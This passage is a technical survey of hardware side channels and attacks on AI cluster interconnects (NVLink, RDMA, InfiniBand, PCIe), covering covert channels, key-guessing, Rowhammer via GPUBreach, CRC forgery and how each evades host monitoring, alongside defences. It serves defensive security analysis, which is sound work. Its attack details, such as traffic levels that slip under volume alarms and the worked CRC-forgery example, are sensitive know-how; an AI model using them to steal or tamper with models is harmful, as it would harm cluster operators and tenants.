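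Neither program used the link between one of the victim's GPUs and one of the spy's, yet the spy's counters for that link rose and fell with the victim's rendering. The readings did not match the full traffic between the victim's two GPUs, but they were consistent enough to tell the characters apart. The paper does not explain what causes this correlation.

According to the paper's threat model, isolation between virtual machines kept the spy from competing with the victim for the link, so the spy learned nothing from timing and relied on the counters. There is some doubt about this, because the paper also lists timing delays among the data collected in the experiment. If the attack did depend on the counters, better control over them might have stopped it, but not the attacks inside a single virtual machine.

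### Why a volume alarm misses the channel

The covert channel in *NVBleed* creates so little traffic that an operator might not notice it by volume. The receiver copies 256 bytes for every bit, and the sender copies another 256 bytes for each 1 and nothing for a 0. At 70.59 kilobits per second, with equal numbers of ones and zeros, the receiver copies about 18 MB/s and the sender about 9 MB/s. The total of 27 MB/s is 0.04% of the 75 GB/s that the three links between the two V100s can carry in each direction. A Blackwell GPU can send twelve times as much, so the same traffic would be about 0.003% of its capacity.

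An alarm set low enough to catch a steady 27 MB/s would go off almost every time a legitimate program used the link. It could work on a link that should be completely idle.

The earlier version in *Beyond the Bridge* was much easier to detect. Its sender copied 1.25 MB for each 1, or about 28 GB/s if half the bits were ones, which is more than a third of what three V100 links can carry. The later version was faster and used about three thousand times less traffic for its signal. Zhang and colleagues tested sender sizes from 256 bytes to 4 MB and found that larger transfers slowed the channel down, so an attacker has no reason to use enough traffic to trigger an alarm.

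The regularity of the transfers might be a better clue. The receiver makes about 70,000 identical small copies per second, which would be unusual for a training job. Byte counters combine these copies with all other traffic on the link, so a detector would need a record of individual transfers or their sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for programs that constantly probe or load NVLink but did not build such a detector, so its detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

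### Leaks through caches and PCIe

NVLink can also give a spy access to another GPU's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) found that a P100 caches data from its own memory even when the request comes from another GPU over NVLink. A spy can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU, fill part of the cache with data from it and later time how long that data takes to read back. If the victim has used that part of the cache since, the spy's data is gone and the read takes about 950 cycles instead of 630.

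Dutta and colleagues identified with 99.91% accuracy, over 7,200 test samples, which of six programs was running. They also saw the average number of cache misses rise from 5,653 to 10,197 as the hidden layer of a small neural network grew from 64 to 512 neurons. They worked on a quiet machine, and other programs would have added noise.

They report a covert channel of 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors, but that speed is hard to reconcile with their timings. The channel used four parts of the cache in parallel. If each bit needs at least one remote read of 630 to 950 cycles, the channel should carry less than 1 megabyte per second on a P100 running at about 1.5 GHz. The reported figure may be in megabits. Even then, the channel would be over 50 times as fast as the one in *NVBleed*.

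The spy runs on a different GPU from the victim, so defences that divide a single GPU's resources among its programs do not stop this attack. However, the spy needs permission to allocate memory on the victim's GPU. A cluster that reserves whole GPUs for each tenant and blocks access between tenants would prevent the attack.

PCIe has a similar timing problem. Intel's processors offer a fixed number of PCIe connections, so many servers use switches or hubs to let several devices share one. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) showed that traffic from one device delays another's on the shared connection, and that an attacker can use these delays to infer what the other device is doing. *USBSnoop* (2025), which applies the idea to USB, describes one scenario in which the attacker used a solid-state drive to measure the delays. An attacker may therefore be able to spy on a GPU without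 using one, if they control another device that shares its PCIe connection.

### Newer hardware and language models

Zhang and colleagues did not test NVLink 3 or NVSwitch, and later public tests of the same channel on A100, H100 or Blackwell NVLink fabrics are hard to find. In a rack with switches, each GPU has its own links to the switch chips, so two programs compete mainly when they send data to or from the same GPU. Tenants with separate GPUs would share only the inside of the switches. Nothing obvious rules out measurable delays there, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

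Other parts of newer machines do leak. NVIDIA's GH200 joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU with NVLink-C2C, and its hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each region of the CPU's memory. By default, after 256 accesses, the driver moves the data into GPU memory in 64 KB pages. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all tenants share one limited pool of these counters, even when an operator has divided the GPU with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's strongest form of partitioning. A program that touches roughly 360 to 380 pages uses up the pool and delays the movement of another tenant's pages.

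This created a covert channel between partitions that carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A second leak came from delays in the shared driver. It let a spy tell language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens (word fragments) a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The spy could learn something even about a tenant that used only the CPU, because the driver sometimes has to wait for that tenant's memory operations before it can move a page.

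NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The second reason is a fair objection to applying *NVBleed* to a cloud that rents out whole servers, but it is weaker for a company or university whose teams share a machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection, because the contention is in the counters and the driver.

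*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* has the most direct results on language models. It tested Ada and Blackwell GPUs without NVLink. A spy on one GPU times reads of its own host memory, which slow down when another GPU writes to many different pages of host memory. These writes make the server look up many addresses, and the authors think the lookups compete with other GPUs' requests at the memory controller. The spy needs no counters and sends nothing to the victim's model.

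The spy estimated how long the model's answers were from the length of each slowdown. The estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 when the researchers set the answer lengths and the spy could separate the requests cleanly. When the model determined the answer lengths, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The whole attack worked in six of nine new runs with larger models. It failed when requests came a second or less apart, and the gaps on a busy commercial service would rarely be longer than that.

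The spy could also sometimes tell when a model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. Balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.5, was 0.955 on a small Qwen model. On a larger Qwen model it was 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and a third run failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B, which usually answered the forbidden requests at full length.

The researchers also tried hard to attack vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, in a setup that moved stored data to host memory. They found no leak in any of four configurations. The channel seems to need sustained writes to host memory above about 2 GB/s, but vLLM wrote in short bursts. The attack therefore works against some ways of running a model but apparently not others, even on similar hardware.

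A victim would be unlikely to notice the spy, since one test model generated 3.06 tokens per second with or without it. The operator might have a better chance on a quiet server. The attack on language models works only when the host's memory is busy, so the spy would have to create that load itself, and the load would show up in ordinary measurements of memory use.

| Study | Hardware | What the programs share | Covert channel | What a spy could infer |
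|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond the Bridge* | V100 | NVLink | 45.5 kbit/s, 3.22% errors | Visible differences between four simulations |
| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | P100, V100 | NVLink | 70.59 kbit/s, 4.78% errors | Which of 18 applications, which of 50 characters |
| Dutta and colleagues | P100 | GPU cache, reached over NVLink | 3.95 MB/s as published, 1.3% errors | Which of six programs, size of a small neural network |
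| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Page-movement counters and driver | 8.5 kbit/s, 1.5% errors | Which language model, number of tokens processed |
| *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | Ada and Blackwell, no NVLink | Host memory controller | 20 bit/s, 0–2% errors | Length of answers, sometimes refusals |

### How well the defences work

Zhang and colleagues tested limits on the counters using the 50 rendered characters. When they reduced the sampling rate to one reading per second, the spy's F1 score was still above 40%, about twenty times the score from guessing. Without any counters, a classifier that estimated the traffic from timing alone scored over 83%. Blocking the counters is worth doing because it has little effect on most tenants and removes the signal used by the attack across virtual machines, but it does not close the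 timing channel.

Removing precise clocks would hinder the attacker's timing measurements more directly, but legitimate programs use the same clocks to measure their performance. An attacker can also build a substitute clock, for example from timer interrupts. Zhang and colleagues discuss removing precise clocks but give no measurements for this defence.

*GPUGuard* (2019) detects contention between programs inside a single GPU using a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, and then separates the programs. It detected every attack in its tests, with a false positive rate of 8.5%. Separating the programs slowed them by 8% to 23% during an attack, and there was no slowdown when the detector found nothing.

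An 8.5% false positive rate would be far too high if a person had to investigate each alarm. Checking each of a rack's 72 GPUs once a minute would produce about 8,800 false alarms a day. But *GPUGuard* responds automatically, so a false positive only causes some slowdown. If that slowdown is the same as for a real attack, the average loss of speed would be between about 0.7% and 2%. An automatic response could make an imprecise detector useful on NVLink too, but Zhang and colleagues point out that GPUGuard does not work across several GPUs and that NVLink's hardware does not support the dynamic partitioning it relies on.

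For the host-memory channel, the researchers tested two defences that prevent the leak without detecting it. If the victim always uses a constant 256 MiB of host memory, the spy can no longer tell a small workload from a large one, even after retraining on the new pattern. This takes up memory bandwidth, and the researchers have not measured the full overhead. The other defence is to put the tenants on separate memory controllers. In a server with two processors, this reduced the spy's measured delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. An operator can often separate tenants this way by choosing which GPUs to assign to each.

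### Counters help attackers as well as defenders

Operators want the same side-channel readings that a spy does. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes using these signals to monitor and validate GPU programs, although other researchers want to suppress them.

Slowing the counters for everyone is a poor compromise. The spy still scored over 40% with one reading per second, which is also the default rate of NVIDIA's monitoring software. A limit strict enough to stop the spy would probably make the operator's readings too sparse to show short bursts.

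Restricting who can read the counters makes more sense, but tenants must not be able to change the restriction. NVIDIA added one in 2019 as an optional part of the driver, and on many clouds customers choose the driver for their own virtual machines. The spy in *NVBleed* needed an older driver only on its own side, so a victim with a fully updated system would have had no protection. If the GPU's firmware enforced the restriction, or the cloud operator blocked old drivers, the operator could keep fast counters without letting tenants read them.

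Tenants would then lose the readings they could use to look for a spy themselves, and would have to trust the operator to do it. The operator's records would also become more sensitive, because a central store of frequent NVLink readings could reveal which models each customer runs and when. An attacker who broke into the monitoring system could learn as much as a spy on every link.

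## Why software on the host sees little of this traffic

Most security software on a server depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, because programs normally have to call the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. An RDMA or NVLink transfer needs the kernel only for setup, and the hardware then moves the data without calling it, so the kernel has nothing to log. Software on the host can therefore catch some attacks on the interconnect, but mostly before a transfer starts or after the damage is done.

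### An ordinary message and an RDMA write

When a program sends an ordinary network message, it hands the data to the kernel. The kernel divides the data into packets, adds the addresses, applies the firewall's rules and passes the packets to the network adapter. The receiving kernel applies its own rules and delivers the data to the right program. Security software at either end can record which program was involved, where the message went and how large it was, and can also block the message.

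Setting up an RDMA write to GPU memory involves the kernel. The receiving program registers a region of GPU memory, which gives its adapter the region's location and what others may do with it. Registration produces a memory key, a number that a remote program must include in every request for that region. Each program also has the kernel create a queue pair, its end of the RDMA connection. The programs then exchange keys, memory addresses and queue pair numbers. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, reports that the standard libraries do this over an unencrypted TCP connection. Software on the host could therefore record even the keys.

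The transfer itself bypasses the kernel. The sending program writes a request into its queue and notifies the adapter by writing to one of its registers, called a doorbell. The adapters move the data between the two GPUs' memories, and the receiving adapter checks each request before it writes anything. The sending program gets a completion notice, but the receiving server's CPU takes no part in the transfer and its software gets no notice.

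A connection can stay open for as long as a job runs, so one setup record may cover a huge amount of data. A Rubin GPU using its full network bandwidth, about 0.22 TB/s in one direction, would send roughly 19 petabytes in a day. The kernel's log would show that two programs connected, but not whether they exchanged gradients or a stolen model.

In newer software, the GPU can start the transfer too. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) explains that GPU threads write the request and ring the doorbell with ordinary memory instructions, so a monitor on the host has no function call to intercept. The paper's tool replaces the doorbell with a page of normal host memory. A CPU thread watches that page, records each request and forwards it to the adapter. In one test on a language model, the tool showed that some servers carried 2.13 times as much traffic as others, which existing profilers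 could not show.

SigmaTrace, a performance tool, loads its own code into the program it monitors, so a malicious program could avoid or disable that code. Tracing the requests that start on the CPU slowed all-reduces by 1.3% on 128 GPUs and by less than 2% on 1,024, so an operator could reasonably use it on trusted jobs. The most detailed mode adds more overhead, and Baydamirli and Unat intend it only for short debugging sessions.

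### A peer read over NVLink

When one GPU reads another's memory over NVLink, host software has even less to log. The program first asks the GPU driver for access to the other GPU's memory. The driver, which runs in the kernel, sets up page tables, which translate the program's addresses into physical memory locations. From then on, any thread on the GPU can read the remote memory with an ordinary load instruction. The GPU translates the address and sends the request over NVLink without contacting the host.

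Software on the host can record the request for access and the launch of the GPU program, but not the program's reads. These reads use no queue pair or doorbell, so SigmaTrace's method would not work here. Some profilers could capture the reads by inserting instructions around every memory access in a GPU program, but Baydamirli and Unat say this is slow.

| Step | Can the host log it for an RDMA write? | Can the host log it for an NVLink peer read? |
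|---|---|---|
| Make memory accessible | Yes, the program registers it through the kernel | Yes, the driver sets up the page tables |
| Issue and exchange keys | Yes, if the exchange is unencrypted | No such step |
| Open a connection | Yes, the kernel creates the queue pair | No such step |
| Transfer data | Only by adding code to the sending program | Only by adding code to the GPU program |
| Report completion | Only in the sending program | Only in the GPU program |

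### What setup records can reveal

The eBPF feature in Linux lets an administrator run small monitoring programs inside the kernel without modifying it. Xing and colleagues used eBPF to record which process created each queue pair. The recording lengthened connection setup from 7.04 to 7.11 milliseconds, or about 1%, and had no effect on transfers. An operator could use such records to raise an alarm when a program connects to a server outside its own job.

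Blocking the connection is harder. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MTRDMA* that eBPF cannot approve or refuse individual queue pairs in the standard Linux kernel. Linux can limit how many RDMA objects a group of programs creates, but a single limit covers queue pairs, memory regions and other types together.

These limits matter because a tenant can slow down its neighbours just by opening too many connections. An adapter keeps the details of active connections in a small on-chip memory, about 2 MB on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6, and has to fetch them over PCIe when they no longer fit. In a test by Wang and colleagues, when one tenant opened 100 queue pairs, another's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second. The link was carrying only about 38 of its 100 gigabits per second, so an alarm for a full link would not have gone off. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes similar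 attacks between containers (isolated programs that share one operating system).

Host software can stop this attack because the attack begins with calls to the kernel. MTRDMA intercepts those calls in the tenant's own process and refuses any that exceed a quota. It cut the victim's throughput loss from 94.5% to 0.08% and added about 36 microseconds to the time needed to create each queue pair. A malicious tenant can tamper with the check, so MTRDMA also relies on the kernel's coarser limit and compares its records with the kernel's to find discrepancies. Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to contain resource use and do not claim that it protects data.

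### InfiniBand's keys

InfiniBand has several access controls in its adapters and switches, and NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes them:

- Partition keys determine which devices can communicate. Full members can reach everyone in a partition, while limited members can reach only full members.
- Memory keys control access to registered memory.
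- Protection domains group queue pairs with the memory they may use. A memory key works only if it belongs to the same protection domain as the queue pair that receives the request.
- Management keys stop unauthorised computers from changing the configuration of adapters and switches.

None of these keys encrypts data. NVIDIA says the hardware enforces them, so even an attacker with administrator rights on a server cannot override them.

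Independent researchers have found ways around the memory controls. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) concluded that InfiniBand's protections were insufficient against attackers both in the network and on the servers. They found 10 vulnerabilities and turned them into six working attacks, according to a talk by Taranov (2021). As Xing and colleagues summarise it, the main problems were that adapters assigned memory keys and queue pair numbers in predictable patterns, and that many programs started their packet sequence numbers from a fixed value. An attacker who had to guess the sequence number could try all 16.8 million possibilities in 10 to 23 seconds, depending on the adapter.

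The software that used RDMA made this worse. Rothenberger and colleagues found that many open-source systems put all their clients in a single protection domain. Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 public systems they examined used memory windows, which can restrict access to a single queue pair.

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that a user without administrator rights could insert packets into another user's connection if both shared a network adapter. The attack worked on both native InfiniBand and RoCE. It was possible because an RDMA packet contains the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, so the receiving adapter cannot tell which of two programs on the same machine sent it. For ordinary TCP connections, the kernel prevents this by keeping each program's connections separate.

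NVIDIA's account and the research are largely compatible. The hardware may enforce every key exactly as NVIDIA describes, but a memory key works for anyone who knows it and can send through a suitable connection. NVIDIA's claim about administrators is therefore too reassuring if it is taken to cover stolen or guessed keys. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that someone with a leaked key can copy data at high speed without being detected.

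How much this matters depends on how the cluster is shared. *NeVerMore* targeted storage systems and assumed that the attacker and victim used the same adapter without virtualisation, which divides an adapter into separate virtual ones. As with the NVLink timing attacks, such sharing is more likely on a university or company cluster than in a cloud that rents out whole servers. An attacker who takes over one program in a training job might use the same method against the others.

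### What has been fixed

It is unclear how many of these weaknesses remain in current adapters. NVIDIA and Broadcom do not appear to have published a list of the ones they have fixed. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still cites the research as evidence that RDMA's built-in security is inadequate, but did not retest the attacks.

Adapter makers can fix some weaknesses by choosing less predictable keys, and programmers can fix others by using separate protection domains and random starting numbers. Adding the sender's queue pair number to each packet would be harder because it requires changing the packet format. Taranov proposed this change in a later talk, along with application-level authentication, encrypted RDMA traffic, and network equipment that detects forged packets. Taranov did not say in the talk that any manufacturer had adopted these proposals.

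Existing encryption for RoCE helps against an attacker on another machine, but not against the local user described in *NeVerMore*. That user's forged packets travel over the same encrypted link as the victim's, so they look legitimate when they arrive.

NVIDIA's recommendations mostly concern management. The company advises operators to change management keys regularly, use a different key for each port and keep a list of which devices should be connected where. These steps address the kind of impersonation Oracle described, but they do not prevent someone from using a stolen memory key.

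### Blocked requests that raise no alarm

When a request arrives with the wrong memory key, the adapter discards it. NVIDIA says this happens "silently", and Xing and colleagues confirm that the receiving program gets no notification. The memory is safe, but the defender may not notice that someone is guessing keys.

InfiniBand devices can send alerts, known as traps, to the subnet manager when they detect a protocol violation. NVIDIA does not specify whether a bad memory key causes one. Its Linux driver counts remote access errors on some adapters, so an operator who checks the count regularly might notice repeated attempts. But the count does not identify the sender, and faulty software can cause the same errors.

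New connections, which eBPF can log in the kernel, may provide a better clue. An attacker who guesses a key wrong may have to reconnect before trying again, and each new connection must be set up on both the attacker's server and the victim's. Hundreds of short connections from one machine would stand out in the log because training jobs normally keep their connections open. An attacker who guesses right the first time, or has stolen the key, would not leave this pattern.

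### The IOMMU and GPUBreach

The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory each device can reach. If a compromised adapter or GPU tries to read memory outside its permitted range, the IOMMU blocks the access and the kernel can log a fault. It is one of the few host defences that act directly on DMA, but it does not cover traffic between GPUs on NVLink, which never passes through the host. Traffic between an adapter and a GPU on the same PCIe switch can also bypass it, depending on how the operator configures the switch.

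The IOMMU does stop some real attacks. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two research teams gained full control of a host from its GPU, but only with the IOMMU off, which he says is the default BIOS setting.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that turning on the IOMMU does not always protect the host. The attack starts in the GPU's memory, not on a link. An ordinary GPU program uses Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which gives it access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. It then makes the GPU write false values into a part of host memory that NVIDIA's driver shares with it. The IOMMU permits these writes because the GPU needs that memory to work normally. The driver trusts the values, and the resulting errors let the attacker take over the server.

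The IOMMU checks where a device writes but not whether the data is harmful, so it would miss bad data that an attacker sent over a link into memory the link is allowed to use. An attacker who had taken over the server could also switch off security agents and delete local logs.

Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits so that memory can detect and repair errors. They note that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the high-bandwidth memory in server GPUs, so the result may not carry over to large AI clusters. But ECC no longer fully protects workstation GPUs. A security notice from OSG (2026), a group that supports shared computing for research, describes a later attack, GPUThor, that overwhelmed ECC on four GPU models.

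According to that notice, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit GPUThor's route from the GPU to the host. This is not a guarantee, and GPUBreach is a reason not to treat it as one. NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and row remapping, in which a GPU replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare. These events appear in driver logs and could warn an operator of a Rowhammer attempt, although ageing memory also causes them.

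### Checking the weights and the outputs

If monitoring the transfer is impractical, a defender can check the model instead. A hash is a short value computed from a file or a block of memory, and with a secure hash, any change to the data almost certainly changes the value. The defender can hash the weights when loading the model and again later, then compare the two values. This would catch even a single flipped bit, which can ruin a model. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that flipping one bit in the exponent of a weight cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. In the common 16-bit format FP16, one such flip can multiply a weight by 65,536.

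Hashing the weights is practical if the GPU does it. If a GPU holds 100 GB of weights and can read its memory at 5 TB/s, one pass takes at least 20 milliseconds, and a secure hash would take longer because of the calculations. Copying the weights to the CPU over PCIe Gen 6 would take about 0.8 seconds and compete with the model's normal traffic. In either case, the check has to read the weights in GPU memory, because the copy on disk may still be intact.

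A hash of the weights does not cover everything that determines a model's answers. In one test, Lin and colleagues changed a single instruction in the GPU's code for matrix arithmetic without changing the weights. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, and a weight hash would still have matched. Hashing the code as well would catch that change, but not a change to the intermediate results that GPUs exchange over the links.

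Training is harder to check because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed value to compare against. An operator can compare hashes of the model copies on different GPUs, which should stay identical in many training setups. But if an attacker alters the gradient total before it reaches the GPUs, every copy receives the same wrong total and the hashes still match. Detecting this requires numerical checks on the all-reduce.

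Output checks test the model's behaviour directly by sending it questions with known answers and looking for changes. If an attack affects a share p of all answers, n random tests will catch at least one affected answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When an attack affects 1% of answers, 100 tests have a 63% chance of catching it and 300 tests have a 95% chance. If it responds only to one question in a million, 300 tests have a 0.03% chance. Small differences in rounding can also change a healthy model's answers, so the operator has to allow some variation.

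Neither method can detect theft, because copying a model leaves its weights and answers unchanged.

### How much the software defences cover

The table compares the main software defences and the IOMMU, which is hardware that the operating system configures. An endpoint security agent is a program that watches a server for signs of intrusion. Where the table gives no figure for overhead, there appears to be no published measurement for AI interconnects.

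| Defence | What it can detect or block | What it misses | Cost | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint security agent | Malicious programs, stolen logins, ordinary connections | RDMA transfers and NVLink reads | Some CPU time | Before, if it catches the intruder early |
| Kernel firewall | Ordinary connections, including those used to exchange RDMA keys | RDMA and NVLink data | Little, since the data bypasses it | Before |
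| eBPF tracing | New queue pairs and the process that created them | What the connection carries | About 1% longer connection setup | Before the transfer, but only as a warning |
| Tracing inside the program | Individual RDMA operations | Programs that disable it; NVLink reads | 1.3% to just under 2% on all-reduces | During or after |
| IOMMU | Device access to forbidden host memory | Harmful data in permitted memory; NVLink | Configuration and some address lookups | Before |
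| Driver logs | Memory errors, GPU resets, link faults | Transfers that cause no error | Little for the logs; ECC can cost 10% of speed and 6% of memory | Usually after |
| Weight hashes | Changed weights | Theft, altered code, altered gradients | At least 20 ms per 100 GB in the example above | After |
| Output checks | Large or frequent changes in answers | Theft, changes with a rare trigger | Extra questions for the model to answer | After |

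Although RoCE packets have ordinary IP addresses and a standard port number, a firewall rule on the host can't block them, because the adapter processes the packets itself and the firewall never receives them. A rule on a network switch could block them.

An attack from a DPU would avoid even more of these defences, because the host's agents do not run there.

Software on the host offers little coverage of the transfers, but it can help detect or prevent other parts of an attack. Most attackers first need to get a program onto a server, and an endpoint agent may catch them at that stage. Limits on who can open RDMA connections, quotas on queue pairs and a correctly configured IOMMU can also prevent some attacks. These are the most useful software defences against theft because they act before any data leaves.

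Hashes and output checks are more useful against tampering than against theft, because an operator who gets a late alarm can still repair an altered model but can't recover a stolen one. If an operator running a model for customers hashes its weights every ten minutes, a change to the weights can affect about ten minutes of answers before the operator reloads a clean copy.

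## Telling an attack from ordinary faults

Links in a large cluster fail, slow down and corrupt data every day without anyone attacking them. An attack that disturbs a link would usually produce the same symptoms, so an alarm has little value until the operator rules out ordinary causes. Operators have good tools for finding a faulty part, but these tools rarely show what caused the fault.

### How links repair errors

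Links detect damaged packets with a checksum, usually a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). If the checksum doesn't match, the sender retransmits the packet, as on NVLink.

Fast links constantly produce errors. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), an article on optical links, gives one wrong bit in a million as the upper limit for a healthy link that uses four signal levels. At that limit, an 800 Gb/s link would have 800,000 wrong bits a second. Forward error correction, which sends extra bits so the receiver can repair small errors itself, fixes nearly all of them.

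According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), each 256-byte block in PCIe 6 has 242 bytes of payload, 8 bytes of CRC and 6 bytes for error correction. The design target is to resend fewer than five blocks in a million. Random damage that gets past the error correction has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of matching the 64-bit CRC.

If resending doesn't help, the two ends of the link retrain, meaning they readjust their signals to each other. A PCIe link has 2 milliseconds for this before it starts over, and the full sequence takes about 9 milliseconds.

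Retraining can hide a problem. Borrill, who promotes a rival link protocol, writes that a PCIe 5 link can run out of time while adjusting and fall back to the speed of the first PCIe generation, which is 12.8 times slower, without reporting an error. A snooping device that weakens the signal might have the same effect, so operators should regularly compare each link's actual speed with its rated speed.

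### Why a CRC does not stop deliberate changes

To calculate a CRC, the hardware treats a packet's bits as one long number and divides it by a fixed number from the published standard, using arithmetic without carries. The remainder is the CRC. It catches every single-bit error and most larger accidental errors, but anyone can compute it because the calculation uses no secret.

An example shows how an attacker can get around a CRC. With the divisor 1011, the message 1101 has the CRC 001. An attacker who wants to change the message to 1001 must flip its second bit. The CRC of that change alone (0100) is 111, so the attacker flips all three bits of the old CRC. This turns 001 into 110, which is the correct CRC for 1001. The attacker did not need to know the other bits of the message. Real standards use longer divisors and a few extra steps, but the method still works.

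An attacker who alters packets inside a switch may not have to recalculate the link-level CRC. It usually covers only one hop, so the switch checks the incoming packet and calculates a new CRC before sending it on. InfiniBand and RoCE packets also carry an end-to-end CRC, which can expose accidental damage inside a switch, but an attacker can update it to match the altered packet. Only cryptographic authentication, where the check value depends on a secret key, prevents an attacker without the key from doing so.

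A rise in CRC errors could still come from a badly fitted tap or clumsy tampering, although dirt is much more likely.

### How often links and servers fail

A link flaps when it goes down and comes back, often within seconds. Even dust in an optical connector can cause this. *Ordered Chaos* (Bonato, Ghalayini and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 5,000 to 60,000 flaps a day in production AI clusters. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a cluster of about 64,000 nodes with 10 flaps a minute, or 14,400 a day, and describes this rate as a conservative worst case that real clusters reached only a small fraction of the time.

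An industry slide that Borrill reproduces gives a far lower estimate of one flap every three hours, or eight a day, for a cluster of 20,000 GPUs. The difference in cluster size cannot explain such a large gap. One possible reason is that the estimate uses a fixed flap rate for every optical module, while a real cluster may have a few bad links that flap repeatedly. An operator would therefore have to measure the normal rate on its own cluster before treating a rise as suspicious.

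Lost packets are also normal. Bonato and colleagues cite loss rates of one packet in 100,000 to one in 10,000 between servers, and up to one in 100 on damaged links before operators isolate them. They also cite measurements in which silent drops and damaged packets between switches and between cards took an average of 161 minutes to locate. An attacker who needs only seconds to copy a model would finish long before then.

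Some operators no longer investigate every flap promptly. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes MRC, a network protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. MRC spreads each connection over many paths, typically 128 to 256. When a packet disappears, MRC resends it on another path and stops using the first one until background tests succeed. It can route around a failed path within tens of microseconds, so the operators leave flapping links between switches in service and give repairs a low priority.

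In their design, a server loses only 0.4% of its capacity if one link between the two layers of switches fails, which makes disruption much less rewarding for an attacker. But if someone briefly unplugs such a link to install a tap, it may be days before anyone investigates.

MRC also gives operators better evidence about some faults. Each packet follows a route chosen in advance, so a test packet can check a known set of links. When a switch is too full to forward a packet, it can remove the data and forward only the header, which signals to the receiver that congestion caused the loss. According to Araujo and colleagues, other losses in AI clusters come mostly from flaps and failures. This distinction could help an operator tell flooding from link damage, but it wouldn't help determine whether an attacker or a badly scheduled job caused the flooding.

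Most failed training runs have causes outside the network. According to figures cited in *SHIFT* (2025), the network caused 15.8% of training failures at Alibaba and 8.3% of failures in Azure's InfiniBand clusters. But the total number of failures is large. In 2024, Meta reported 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Borrill quotes more recent ByteDance figures of 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months. Implicit failures, such as hangs and slowdowns, come without a clear error message.

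Slow servers are especially hard to interpret. The GPUs in a training job work in step, so one slow server can delay thousands of them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses a cluster of 504 GPUs, describes servers that operators repeatedly removed because they had slowed down. It cites Wu and colleagues, who found that slow components affected 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 34.59% on average. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who found delays in 42.5% of jobs but attributed them mainly to uneven workloads and software pauses. A slow job is therefore very weak evidence that another tenant is interfering with it.

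| Symptom | Ordinary causes | Attack with the same symptom | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| More CRC errors and resent packets | Dirt, ageing, loose connector | A tap that weakens the signal | Physical inspection, earlier signal readings |
| A link goes down and returns | Dust, faulty optical module | Someone unplugs it to install a device | Maintenance and door records |
| Congestion | A large all-reduce, poor scheduling | Another tenant floods the network | Sender addresses in packet headers |
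| One server slows the job | Heat, failing hardware, uneven work | Contention that another tenant creates | Whether the slowdown stops when that tenant moves |
| Wrong numbers but no reported error | Defective chip | Altered gradients | Repeating the work on other hardware |

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption, a wrong value that no hardware check reports, is the fault that most resembles tampering. Google estimated in *Gemini* (2023) that it would affect the training of the first Gemini models every week or two. In 2024, Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3 training to it.

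Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had removed from service because they silently corrupted data. They paired each one with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. The software produced exactly the same results on any two healthy servers, so any difference between the paired servers had to come from the faulty hardware.

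In training from scratch, the loss (the usual measure of a model's error) looked the same on the faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. The largest gradient error was 5.1% of the gradient's overall size. One server showed no difference until step 450. In fine-tuning, most faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy one. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model answered none of that task's test questions correctly.

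An operator who monitors only the loss could miss an attacker who makes similarly small changes. But a bad processor is the first cause to suspect when numbers are wrong. All the servers in the study had passed tests of their communication links, so their faults probably arose in the calculations.

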